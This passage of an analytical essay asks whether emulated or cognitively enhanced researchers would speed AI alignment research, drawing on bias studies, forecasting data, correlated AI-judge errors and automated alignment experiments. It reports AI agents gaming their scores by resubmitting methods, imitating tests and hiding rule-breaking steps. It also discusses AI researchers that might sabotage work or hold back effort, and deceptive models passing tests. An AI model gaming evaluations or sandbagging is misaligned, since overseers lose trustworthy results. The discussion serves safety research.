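The 2026 results also have checkable answers, which makes having many AI agents unusually useful. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can reject any number of wrong attempts without anyone having to read them. In a public statement reported in Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, but the two had a Lean-verified version by 22 August. OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checked it in only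 17 hours. Some questions in alignment research can be checked this way, such as whether a program meets a precise specification. But if 10,000 agents each proposed a way to give a superhuman AI the right goals, no program could pick out the one that works.

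## Whether more of the same minds can recognise a right answer

Without a program to pick out the proposal that works, researchers would have to do it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are especially bad at this. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that people's belief that they have solved alignment is not yet good evidence that they have. If so, researchers lack good judgement more than they lack ideas or time.

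### The alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. Physicists can now do this by knocking particles out of the nuclei of lead atoms. Knowing how should feel different from only seeming to know, but the alchemists could not tell the difference.

Most fields can survive such mistakes. Scientists cling to their theories, but experiments keep contradicting the wrong ones, and eventually a new generation gives them up. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the makers of a superhuman AI would not get a second chance, so they would have to be right before building it. They cite Einstein as evidence that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before satellite clocks would have made its effects obvious. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann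 would notice when they were rationalising, and would not be systematically overconfident even though they would still make mistakes.

Einstein's success shows that a theorist can be right with little evidence, but not that he can tell when he is right. Einstein also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked.

Alchemy also gave way to chemistry without anyone becoming more intelligent. Chemists learned to weigh and measure more carefully, and they found their mistakes through experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this took centuries of failures, which humanity survived because a failed alchemist did not kill everyone. Their argument is therefore weaker if researchers can safely test alignment proposals. One reviewer of their book thinks alignment is more like raising an army that will not stage a coup than like alchemy. Understanding why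 soldiers might rebel takes no new science, but it is hard to know whether soldiers who obey in exercises will also obey in a crisis.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

Poor judgement limits what extra researcher-hours can achieve. Suppose 1 in 100 of the proposals that researchers take seriously would work, and that the researchers accept 90% of those that would work and 10% of those that would fail. Out of 10,000 proposals, they accept 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has only an 8% chance of working. Emulations with the same judgement could review 100,000 proposals in the same time, and would accept 900 good ones and 9,900 bad ones. They would find a proposal they accepted sooner, but it would still have only an 8% chance of working.

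| Proposals that would work | Failing proposals that researchers accept | Chance that an accepted proposal works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

Enhanced researchers could have better ideas and reject more of the bad ones. Emulations could also reject more bad ideas if they spent their extra time on checking and if more checking exposed more of the flaws. But an alchemist who spent another fifty years checking his theory with the same concepts and furnace might only have become more confident in it.

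### Intelligence and bias

The case for enhancement assumes that more intelligent people have better judgement. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should improve them. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete, and that understanding a danger makes it feel concrete. For example, someone who knows how viruses spread is afraid of a used needle, even though the virus is invisible.

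Experiments on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions, give this view little support. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed many of them in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). In one, Americans read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and about 78% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The bias was as large among people of above-median intelligence as among the rest. In other studies, the psychologists looked at 15 issues where people's circumstances influenced their beliefs, such as smokers' views on second-hand smoke. The more intelligent students were no less biased on any of them.

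Intelligence did help when the experimenters told people to set their beliefs aside. In one task, people had to judge whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from the premises that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes. The conclusion does follow, and more intelligent people were better at ignoring that it is false. So intelligence seems to make people better at setting an opinion aside once they decide to, but no more likely to think of doing it.

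People also tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that it was slightly larger in people with higher test scores, while Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found no relation. Neither result supports the hope that smarter people will catch themselves rationalising. However, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues treated the blind spot as an exception, and that most biases are weaker in more able people. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) also notes that scores on rationality tests rise with fluid intelligence.

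Most of the people in the bias experiments were university students, and their narrow range of ability would make correlations look smaller, although several of the correlations were close to zero. The experiments can't rule out that people far smarter than von Neumann would be different. But they suggest that selecting genomes only for test scores would not reliably produce people who question their own theories.

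### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test judgement more directly, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who forecast world events over two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The researchers scored each forecast by how far its probabilities were from the actual outcome.

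| Difference between forecasters | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| How often they updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that a forecaster who was 1 SD more intelligent was on average 0.22 SD more accurate. If this relation stayed linear, an extra 3 SDs of intelligence would make a forecaster 0.66 SD more accurate, enough to move from the middle of the group to about the 75th percentile. The real effect may be larger, because the intelligence tests were short and the forecasters were already an able group, who did about as well as MIT students on one of the tests. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence also consistently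 predicted accuracy in a later tournament.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. If the two groups were about the same size, a correlation of 0.30 between teamwork and accuracy means that team members were about 0.6 SD more accurate than people working alone. If the same linear relationship between intelligence and accuracy holds, an equal gain would take 2.7 SDs of intelligence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a training course of less than an hour also improved accuracy, by 6 to 11%.

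Researchers dispute these gains from teams and training. The forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have scored well by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. Hauenstein and colleagues adjusted for this statistically in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), and the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of the skill. She has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which all forecasters answer the same questions at the same time.

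Frequent updating had the highest correlation with accuracy, but it helps largely because forecasters can use new information. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effect of intelligence remained. Emulations could reconsider an alignment proposal much more often than humans could, but they would have no new information to learn from unless someone ran new experiments.

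The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their results on a test of abstract reasoning fell from 0.22 on the tournament's first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, probably because practice and regular accuracy scores let less intelligent forecasters catch up. Researchers who judge whether a plan for superhuman AI will work get no such scores, so the 0.22 figure may be the better guide to alignment. But even that figure comes from questions that stayed open for an average of 109 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the relationship between short-term and longer-term accuracy as an open question.

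### Can copies correct one another?

A group can have better judgement than any of its members. Suppose five judges are each independently right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. Exactly three are right 31% of the time, exactly four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Five identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority is right only 70% of the time.

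| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 identical judges | Majority of 5 independent judges | Majority of 25 independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called his jury theorem, in 1785. Adding judges helps only if each one is right more often than not. If alignment researchers are in the alchemists' position, the bottom row applies to them, and a larger panel of independent judges is more likely to be wrong.

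Real judges are somewhere between identical and independent. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel holds about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent judges. This number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many judges join. At a correlation of 0.9, which seems plausible for copies who have recently separated, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

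Nobody can yet measure how often emulations would make the same mistakes, but researchers have measured this for AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

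Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so even a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

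In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three of the year's strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models were even more highly correlated, and contrasted this with earlier estimates for people.

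| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three older models forecasting events (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.6 to 5 |

A group of models can produce the right answer and still fail to choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they outvoted the ones that were right. A group of emulated researchers could likewise vote down the right idea about alignment even if one of them had it.

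AI models may have more in common than people do, because companies train them on much of the same text. But even the most similar models in these tests were less alike than two fresh copies of one person would be. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same starting model, changing only the random seed, and the correlation of their errors was only 0.36 to 0.39.

### How emulations could check their work

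Operators could reduce shared errors by emulating several different people. If the correlation between people is 0.2, twenty different researchers are worth about four independent judges, far more than a thousand copies of one researcher. Alignment researchers who have read the same papers and worked together may be more correlated than that, so operators might do better to include people from other fields. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared patterns other than meaning in text written by 38 AI models. The least similar pairs of models shared about half as many errors above chance as the most similar pairs. A similar comparison of people's writing might help operators choose whom to emulate, though nobody has tried it.

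But diversity does not make up for low accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, double the number, but its majority vote was right only slightly more often, 91.5% of the time instead of 90%. The three strongest models alone did better, at 93.3%. A hundred enhanced people would already differ from one another and might also judge more accurately, so they would depend less on diversity.

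Operators could also assign some emulations to look for flaws. The experiments on myside bias give a reason to expect this to work, since more intelligent people were better at setting their opinions aside when told to. With emulations, operators could also restore a copy of a researcher from before she had her idea and show her the proposal as a stranger's work, so she would have no theory to defend. If each critic had a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, ten independent critics would catch it 97% of the time. But if spotting the flaw required a concept none of them had, as it did for the alchemists, even ten thousand critics would miss it.

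Operators could also use saved copies to test how much a verdict depends on chance. They could restart a researcher from the same saved state a hundred times and give her the same proposal, changing the order of the arguments or the apparent author. If she accepted it in 60 runs and rejected it in 40, they would know not to rely on any single verdict. If she accepted it every time, her verdict would be stable but could still be wrong.

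Long reflection is harder to assess. Forecasters who spent more time on each question were more accurate, but they may have used the time to look up facts, or cared more about getting it right. An emulation with fifty subjective years could study the history of failed theories and recheck every assumption in her own theory, but she could also become more attached to it. Trammell expects developers eventually to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, because networks are easier to alter than brains. Operators of faithful emulations could vary only the emulations' training and experience, but over fifty years this might make copies of the same person disagree in useful ways.

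The most promising use of the extra time may be practising judgement. Operators could give emulations thousands of old scientific disputes whose outcomes the emulations did not know, ask how confident they were in each theory, and score them as the tournaments scored forecasters. Practice and feedback seem to have narrowed the gap between more and less intelligent forecasters within two years, and an emulation running at five times human speed could get ten years of practice in that time. But people would already have solved all the practice problems, and an emulation that judged those well might still be wrong about alignment.

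## Evidence from alignment research itself

Old scientific disputes give only indirect evidence about alignment. A small number of people have worked on alignment itself for about two decades, and AI agents have recently joined them. Their record gives more direct evidence on whether the field lacks ideas or hours of work.

### Researchers who do not stack

In 2023 Soares wrote that leading alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that each skilled newcomer with a strong vision starts in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and he thought that adding John Wentworth, with his third approach, did not really speed up either of them. Like-minded colleagues and support staff could make one leader perhaps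 twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed.

He thinks this happens because there are so many possible approaches. Most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them, few have one, and each person's intuition leads to a different approach. In his own model, which he called crappy, every leader's approach eventually works but takes 30 years, so adding leaders does not produce a solution sooner.

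His readers objected to the fixed 30 years. One pointed out that if the time varies randomly around an average of 30 years, the first of *n* leaders to succeed does so after 30 ÷ *n* years on average, just as if they had all worked perfectly together on one project. Another agreed that more attempts help, but added that each attempt may need some minimum time. The table gives the average number of calendar years until the first success, if every approach eventually works:

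| Time each approach takes | One leader | Ten leaders | One leader at 5 times speed | Ten leaders at 5 times speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 years on average, with no minimum | 30 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| At least 20 years, plus 10 on average | 30 | 21 | 6 | 4.2 |

Speed helps in every row, while extra leaders help a lot only if some approaches can succeed quickly. So Soares's observation, if correct, favors emulating the existing leaders over hiring new ones. Copies of one leader would also share her guiding intuition, so their work should combine better than that of different leaders. But if most current directions will fail, as another reader suspected, operators would do better to emulate every leader they could find.

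Enhancement would help if a guiding intuition depends on ability. However, one reader noted that the field had found about five leaders with that intuition among some 300 people, while the world has hundreds of thousands of people at +4 SD. Hardly any of them have tried to work on alignment, so the shortage of leaders may be partly a failure of recruitment.

Other readers blamed the field's culture. Academic journals make authors build on earlier work, whereas alignment researchers who publish on internet forums get more credit for inventing their own frameworks. If so, better incentives would make researchers build on each other's work more without anyone becoming smarter or faster.

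Christiano doubts that safety research is harder to do in parallel than other AI research. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he divided alignment into three kinds of work that suit different people. Some people would look for approaches that still work for very powerful systems. Others would run experiments on human reasoning, such as whether people can judge a debate between two AIs. A third group would build the most promising ideas into real machine-learning systems.

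Christiano also described a case of stacking. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI had started with debate and others with amplification, which breaks hard questions into easier ones, but the two groups ended up running similar experiments. The gap between OpenAI and DeepMind was narrowing too. But he added that alignment was still far from having a method that everyone expected to make progress. Both his account and Soares's could be true if researchers stack well once they have experiments to argue about, and badly while they are still looking for the right concepts.

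### A hundred years of research in one year

An alignment researcher commenting on LessWrong also argued for more research hours. The commenter imagined a careful developer with a one-year lead over its competitors that wanted to fit more than a hundred years of alignment research into that year. In the commenter's view, this would not clearly require superhuman AI, because enough trustworthy systems as able and well informed as today's top alignment researchers, running at 100 times their speed, would suffice.

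Apart from the speed, that describes emulated researchers well. Existing chips might run them at five times human speed, at which a hundred years of serial work would take twenty calendar years. The commenter was also explaining how to get a century of research, not arguing that a century would be enough, so someone who thinks today's researchers would spend that century refining a wrong idea can accept the whole comment.

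The commenter's developer would also have the advantage of advanced AI to experiment on. Emulations working during a halt would have only the systems that existed when it began. They could test their ideas on those, but might have to use theory to predict whether the results would hold for a more capable system.

### How many people have tried

Perhaps very few people have worked on the hardest parts of alignment. If many able people had instead tried for decades without success, that would be some evidence of an insight bottleneck. In *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) listed everyone they knew of who was working directly on how to align a superintelligent AI. They named the Alignment Research Center (which pursues an idea of Christiano's), a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered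 individuals. Most other people in AI safety work in areas such as policy, measuring what models can do, and limiting the damage a misaligned model could cause. Nguyen and Barnett did not claim that this was a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

In the longest reply under *PSA*, a commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including research on supervising AI systems at tasks people cannot easily check, on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and on what happens inside neural networks. Many of these researchers hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and improve their methods as they go. The commenter thought it would be a mistake to assume that such gradual progress doesn't help, but agreed that the field underrates work on methods that would hold at any level of capability.

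Another commenter asked which of two problems Nguyen and Barnett meant. One is to find methods that work however capable AI becomes. The other is to align only the first superintelligent systems, which might be much easier, and might be enough if those systems had time to align their successors. More researcher-hours are more likely to solve the second problem than the first, because it is closer to what people already do.

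These counts show little about how much the field has grown. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, which is hard to distinguish from "a few hundred" in 2026, and each count uses a different definition of an alignment researcher.

Suppose that, on the narrow count, an average of 30 people had worked on the foundations of alignment for twenty years. That is 600 researcher-years, which twenty emulations at five times human speed would match in six years. If each researcher-year had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem, the field would still have had about a 55% chance of failing. So its failure so far is only weak evidence that people of present ability cannot succeed.

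### Theory or trial and error

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Benson-Tilsen thinks people will get only one attempt at building a safe superhuman AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that solving a problem in one attempt depends more on theory than on trial and error, so ideas matter unusually much in alignment. People who only want to build a powerful AI can keep trying, because an attempt that falls short of superhuman AI doesn't kill anyone. He concludes that more brainpower should help safety more than it helps people build dangerous AI.

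The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists ways this could go wrong, although Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them. Smarter people speed up whatever research depends most on difficult ideas, including theoretical research on how to build more capable AI. Governments can detect large training runs by their chips and electricity use, but someone can do theoretical work on an ordinary computer. Far more people do this work than work on alignment, and it may attract enhanced people for the same reasons it attracts clever people now. Enhanced researchers would therefore make a halt on frontier AI harder to maintain. Governments could track emulations more easily, because each one needs thousands of chips.

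Commenters under *PSA* disagreed about whether alignment needs theory at all. One thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because developers had built human-level AI with computing power, data and trial and error, without first understanding intelligence. They expected alignment to advance the same way, by answering narrow questions such as whether reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that the model is going wrong. More researcher-hours would clearly help with such questions.

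Another commenter proposed asking whether the inventors of a past technology could still have succeeded if experiments had become extremely expensive. The commenter thought that with good theory, people could still have built the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft at 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough to build them by trial and error alone.

A critic replied that the bomb's designers needed values that nobody could calculate from first principles, such as how readily atomic nuclei react with neutrons, and that physicists had to build experimental piles of uranium to measure them. But others in the discussion pointed out that before any pile sustained a chain reaction, physicists knew a pile would be dangerous if each splitting nucleus caused more than one other to split, because the reaction would then grow exponentially. They also knew what to measure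 and had already invented control rods.

This is a better precedent for alignment than either pure theory or pure trial and error. The physicists did many experiments, but they could measure how close they were to the point where an experiment could run away. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of that measure. Emulated researchers could do many safe experiments with weak systems, but without such a measure they would not know which experiment was the last safe one. Finding one seems to require greater ability, although the physicists of the 1930s found theirs without enhancement.

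### Which work needs what

Alignment research is too varied to have a single bottleneck. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people judge the results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can judge a result only by thinking about it. He regards much of alignment research as normal science but some of it as conceptual, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research.

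The table applies this to four areas of alignment. The last two columns are judgements, since nobody has measured how either group would perform.

| Area | How people judge results | What progress waits for | What would help most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of minds and goals | Mostly by thinking | New concepts | Greater ability, then speed |
| Interpretability | By experiment, once they know what to look for | Hours of examination, and better concepts | Copies, with a few abler people |
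| Experiments on training | By measurement | Researchers' time and computing power | Copies |
| Evaluation | By measurement, but the tests may miss things | Better tests and access to evidence | Greater ability to design tests, copies to run them |

Theoretical work on minds and goals, such as working out what it would mean for a superhuman system to want the right things, mostly has to be done in sequence, so adding people helps little. Speed would help if today's researchers can find the needed concepts but would take decades. If they can't, only greater ability would help. Researchers also most need to recognise a right answer in this area, and it is unclear from the experiments on bias whether smarter people would be better at this.

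Interpretability researchers try to work out what the computations inside a trained network do. They can divide a network into parts, study each separately, and test an explanation by changing a part and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Two thousand emulations could cover far more of a network than a hundred enhanced people. But if the field divides networks into the wrong kinds of parts, more researchers will only add detail to a misleading account, whereas one person with a better idea of what to look for could redirect all the others.

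In training experiments, researchers change how a model learns and measure whether it behaves better. Different people can test different methods at the same time, but thinking faster helps less because a run on a large model can take weeks or months. Enhanced researchers would waste fewer runs on bad ideas, which would matter most where each run is expensive.

Evaluation means finding out whether a particular AI system is safe. Copies are ideal for running a thousand existing tests. Designing a test that a deceptive model could not recognise and pass is much harder, and running a flawed test more times does not fix it.

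### What evaluators lack

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's assessment of its own models shows that evaluation methods still need much improvement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

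If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve, unless alignment methods improve too. The review doesn't settle what those methods lack. It was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so more time and access might have resolved some of the doubts. But testers who don't know whether their methods would detect a problem also need better methods.

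Lack of access can limit evaluators even when they have plenty of time. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusions, and making them smarter or copying them a thousand times wouldn't change that. Greater ability might still help researchers interpret the evidence they can see. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain how to combine it.

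### AI agents that fix alignment failures

Since 2026, researchers have been able to add many researcher-hours to one kind of alignment work and observe the effect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. They could see and build on each other's results.

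Each fault had three to five tests. Each test measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. For example, raising the score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. A separate program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

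The agents improved the models on all ten faults. The researchers also tried three checks outside the tests that the agents were trying to improve:

- On a hidden test that the agents never saw, the top-scoring method for each of the ten faults beat the original model.
- The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

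Optimising for a single test did not improve results on other tests, so the agents' success depended on people having already built several good tests for each fault.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented and scored. The 30 resulting ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

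The comparison favored the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, while the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents could have won comfortably just by trying more ideas. The people supplied 30 ideas for seven faults, or about four per fault. If human and AI ideas varied in quality along the same bell curve, the best of four would be about 1 standard deviation above average and the best of 150 about 2.6.

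The experiment is therefore good evidence that researchers' hours limit progress in this kind of work. Chen and colleagues say that progress on such faults had been limited by researchers' time, because people were slow to propose methods, run experiments and check the results. The agents removed much of the delay. Giving them a human idea to start from did not improve their results, and agents that explored a wider range of methods did no better. If the field had lacked an insight that good researchers could supply, the human ideas should have helped, though the people who supplied them were not the field's leaders.

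Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those attempts. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, made training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers could catch this because they had fixed the rules in advance and had another AI read the code. They chose the study's ten faults partly because success was measurable, and contrasted them with harder problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

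### Deciding what to measure

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied a task closer to the work people did for Chen and colleagues. Its AI agents created benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, but people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. The paper also introduced HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate "hacks", places where a system gets a good score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. Current agents could not locate hacks well enough.

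So people added little when agents had good tests to optimise for, and a lot when someone had to decide what to test. This difference may shrink as models improve, but it fits the view that alignment has plenty for extra workers to do, and that their work depends on a smaller number of ideas about what counts as success.

Carlsmith expects experimental work to help with conceptual work. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, predict how they will behave in new situations and detect deliberate deception. People could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was less hopeful. Companies can ultimately judge research on AI capabilities by revenue or by how many chips factories produce, but people have to judge alignment for themselves, and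 their judgement may be faulty. The commenter suspects that alignment may be inherently harder to automate for this reason.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a related objection from Yudkowsky and Wentworth as "garbage in, garbage out". Developers want AI to solve alignment because they cannot do it themselves, but an AI they train to do this research may just learn to repeat their bad ideas. An emulated researcher would have the same problem, because a faithful copy starts with all of the original's bad ideas. Enhanced people would also learn from today's researchers, but might be better at spotting errors in what they were taught.

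### When the researcher is an AI

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety case even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly in systematic ways. Undetected errors could then build up, and even correct results could add up to too much confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why this could be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. We can ask how far each would apply to emulated or enhanced people:

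| Why AI research may mislead | Copies of today's researchers | Enhanced people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss | Mostly avoid this | Mostly avoid this |
| AI mistakes do not resemble human mistakes | Avoid this if the emulation is faithful | Mostly avoid this |
| People may be unable to evaluate the arguments | Rarely a problem | A serious problem |
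| Similar systems make the same mistakes | A serious problem | A smaller problem |

Operators could bring back the first problem by keeping only the copies whose work reviewers liked best. After many rounds, they would have selected for persuasiveness as well as good research.

The third row is a problem for enhancement. If someone at +7 SD produced a solution that nobody else could follow, the rest of the world would have to trust her. Enhanced people could check each other's work, and they might be good at explaining their reasoning. But governments would still have to decide whether to end a halt based on the judgment of a small group whose members might have good reasons to disagree. An emulation of a known researcher would be easier to argue with.

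### Cheap copies

Emulation's main advantages are speed and copying, and AI systems already have both. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for experiments. An emulation costing $40,000 an hour would run for less than 90 seconds on the same budget.

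At these prices, nobody would use emulations for work that agents can do well. The prices do not show that AI is thousands of times better value, because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a good researcher's. Agents can already do experiments on training well, at least for known faults with good tests, and probably routine evaluation too. Copies of human researchers would have helped most in these same areas.

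AI systems are also likely to take over more of the alignment work before emulation is possible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. A halt on frontier AI might freeze this progress, but people might still be able to use the models they already had. Emulations that arrived twenty years into a halt would then have to offer something that the models of the 2020s could not.

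Emulations could serve as trusted reviewers. A faithful emulation of a person whom others have known for decades would have human motives and make mostly human mistakes. It could judge conceptual work that no test can score, and look for errors or sabotage in what AI researchers produce. But ordinary people can do this too, at about a fiftieth of the cost per hour of thought, so emulation would be worth the money only if the right reviewers were very scarce or the work was urgent. The case for it is strongest when only one expert understands a difficult area and thousands of AI-written papers are waiting for her to review.

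Cheap AI labour weakens the case for enhancement less than the case for faster, copied minds. If AI agents can do most of the experiments, progress depends more on the people who decide which experiments matter, and an enhanced researcher with ten thousand agents could test her ideas much sooner than one without. Enhancement would lose this advantage if AI systems became better than enhanced people at having and judging ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this could happen quickly for ideas that a computer can check, but people would still need some reason to believe the AI about other ideas.

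### Carlsmith's challenge

Carlsmith defines an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) as an AI that safely does every task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If developers can build one, they can run many copies of it, each working much faster than a person. Carlsmith asks anyone who thinks even this would not solve alignment to explain why smarter or emulated people would do better.

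Advocates of emulation have trouble explaining what it would add to an alignment MVP. Faithful copies of today's best researchers would be no more capable than the MVP, and probably slower and more expensive. They would not be more trustworthy either, because Carlsmith's definition already requires the MVP to be safe. If no amount of top-human-level research is enough, emulations would fail too.

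They can reply that developers may never get a safe AI researcher. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. An AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best work, or developers might be unable to tell whether its conceptual arguments were any good. Training a safe AI researcher requires at least some success in giving it human-like values, whereas an emulation would have them from the start. This is a real advantage, but it makes emulation a substitute for AI that people cannot trust, without raising the limits of human ability.

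Advocates of enhancement can answer that their researchers would be more able than any top human expert. This helps only if the problem is too hard for today's best researchers but solvable by people at +7 SD. Carlsmith also allows for alignment MVPs that help build somewhat more capable successors, which in turn build others, all short of superintelligence. Enhanced people would have to do better than the last AIs in that chain. They might if people had less reason to trust each successive AI, since enhanced people do not depend on such a chain.

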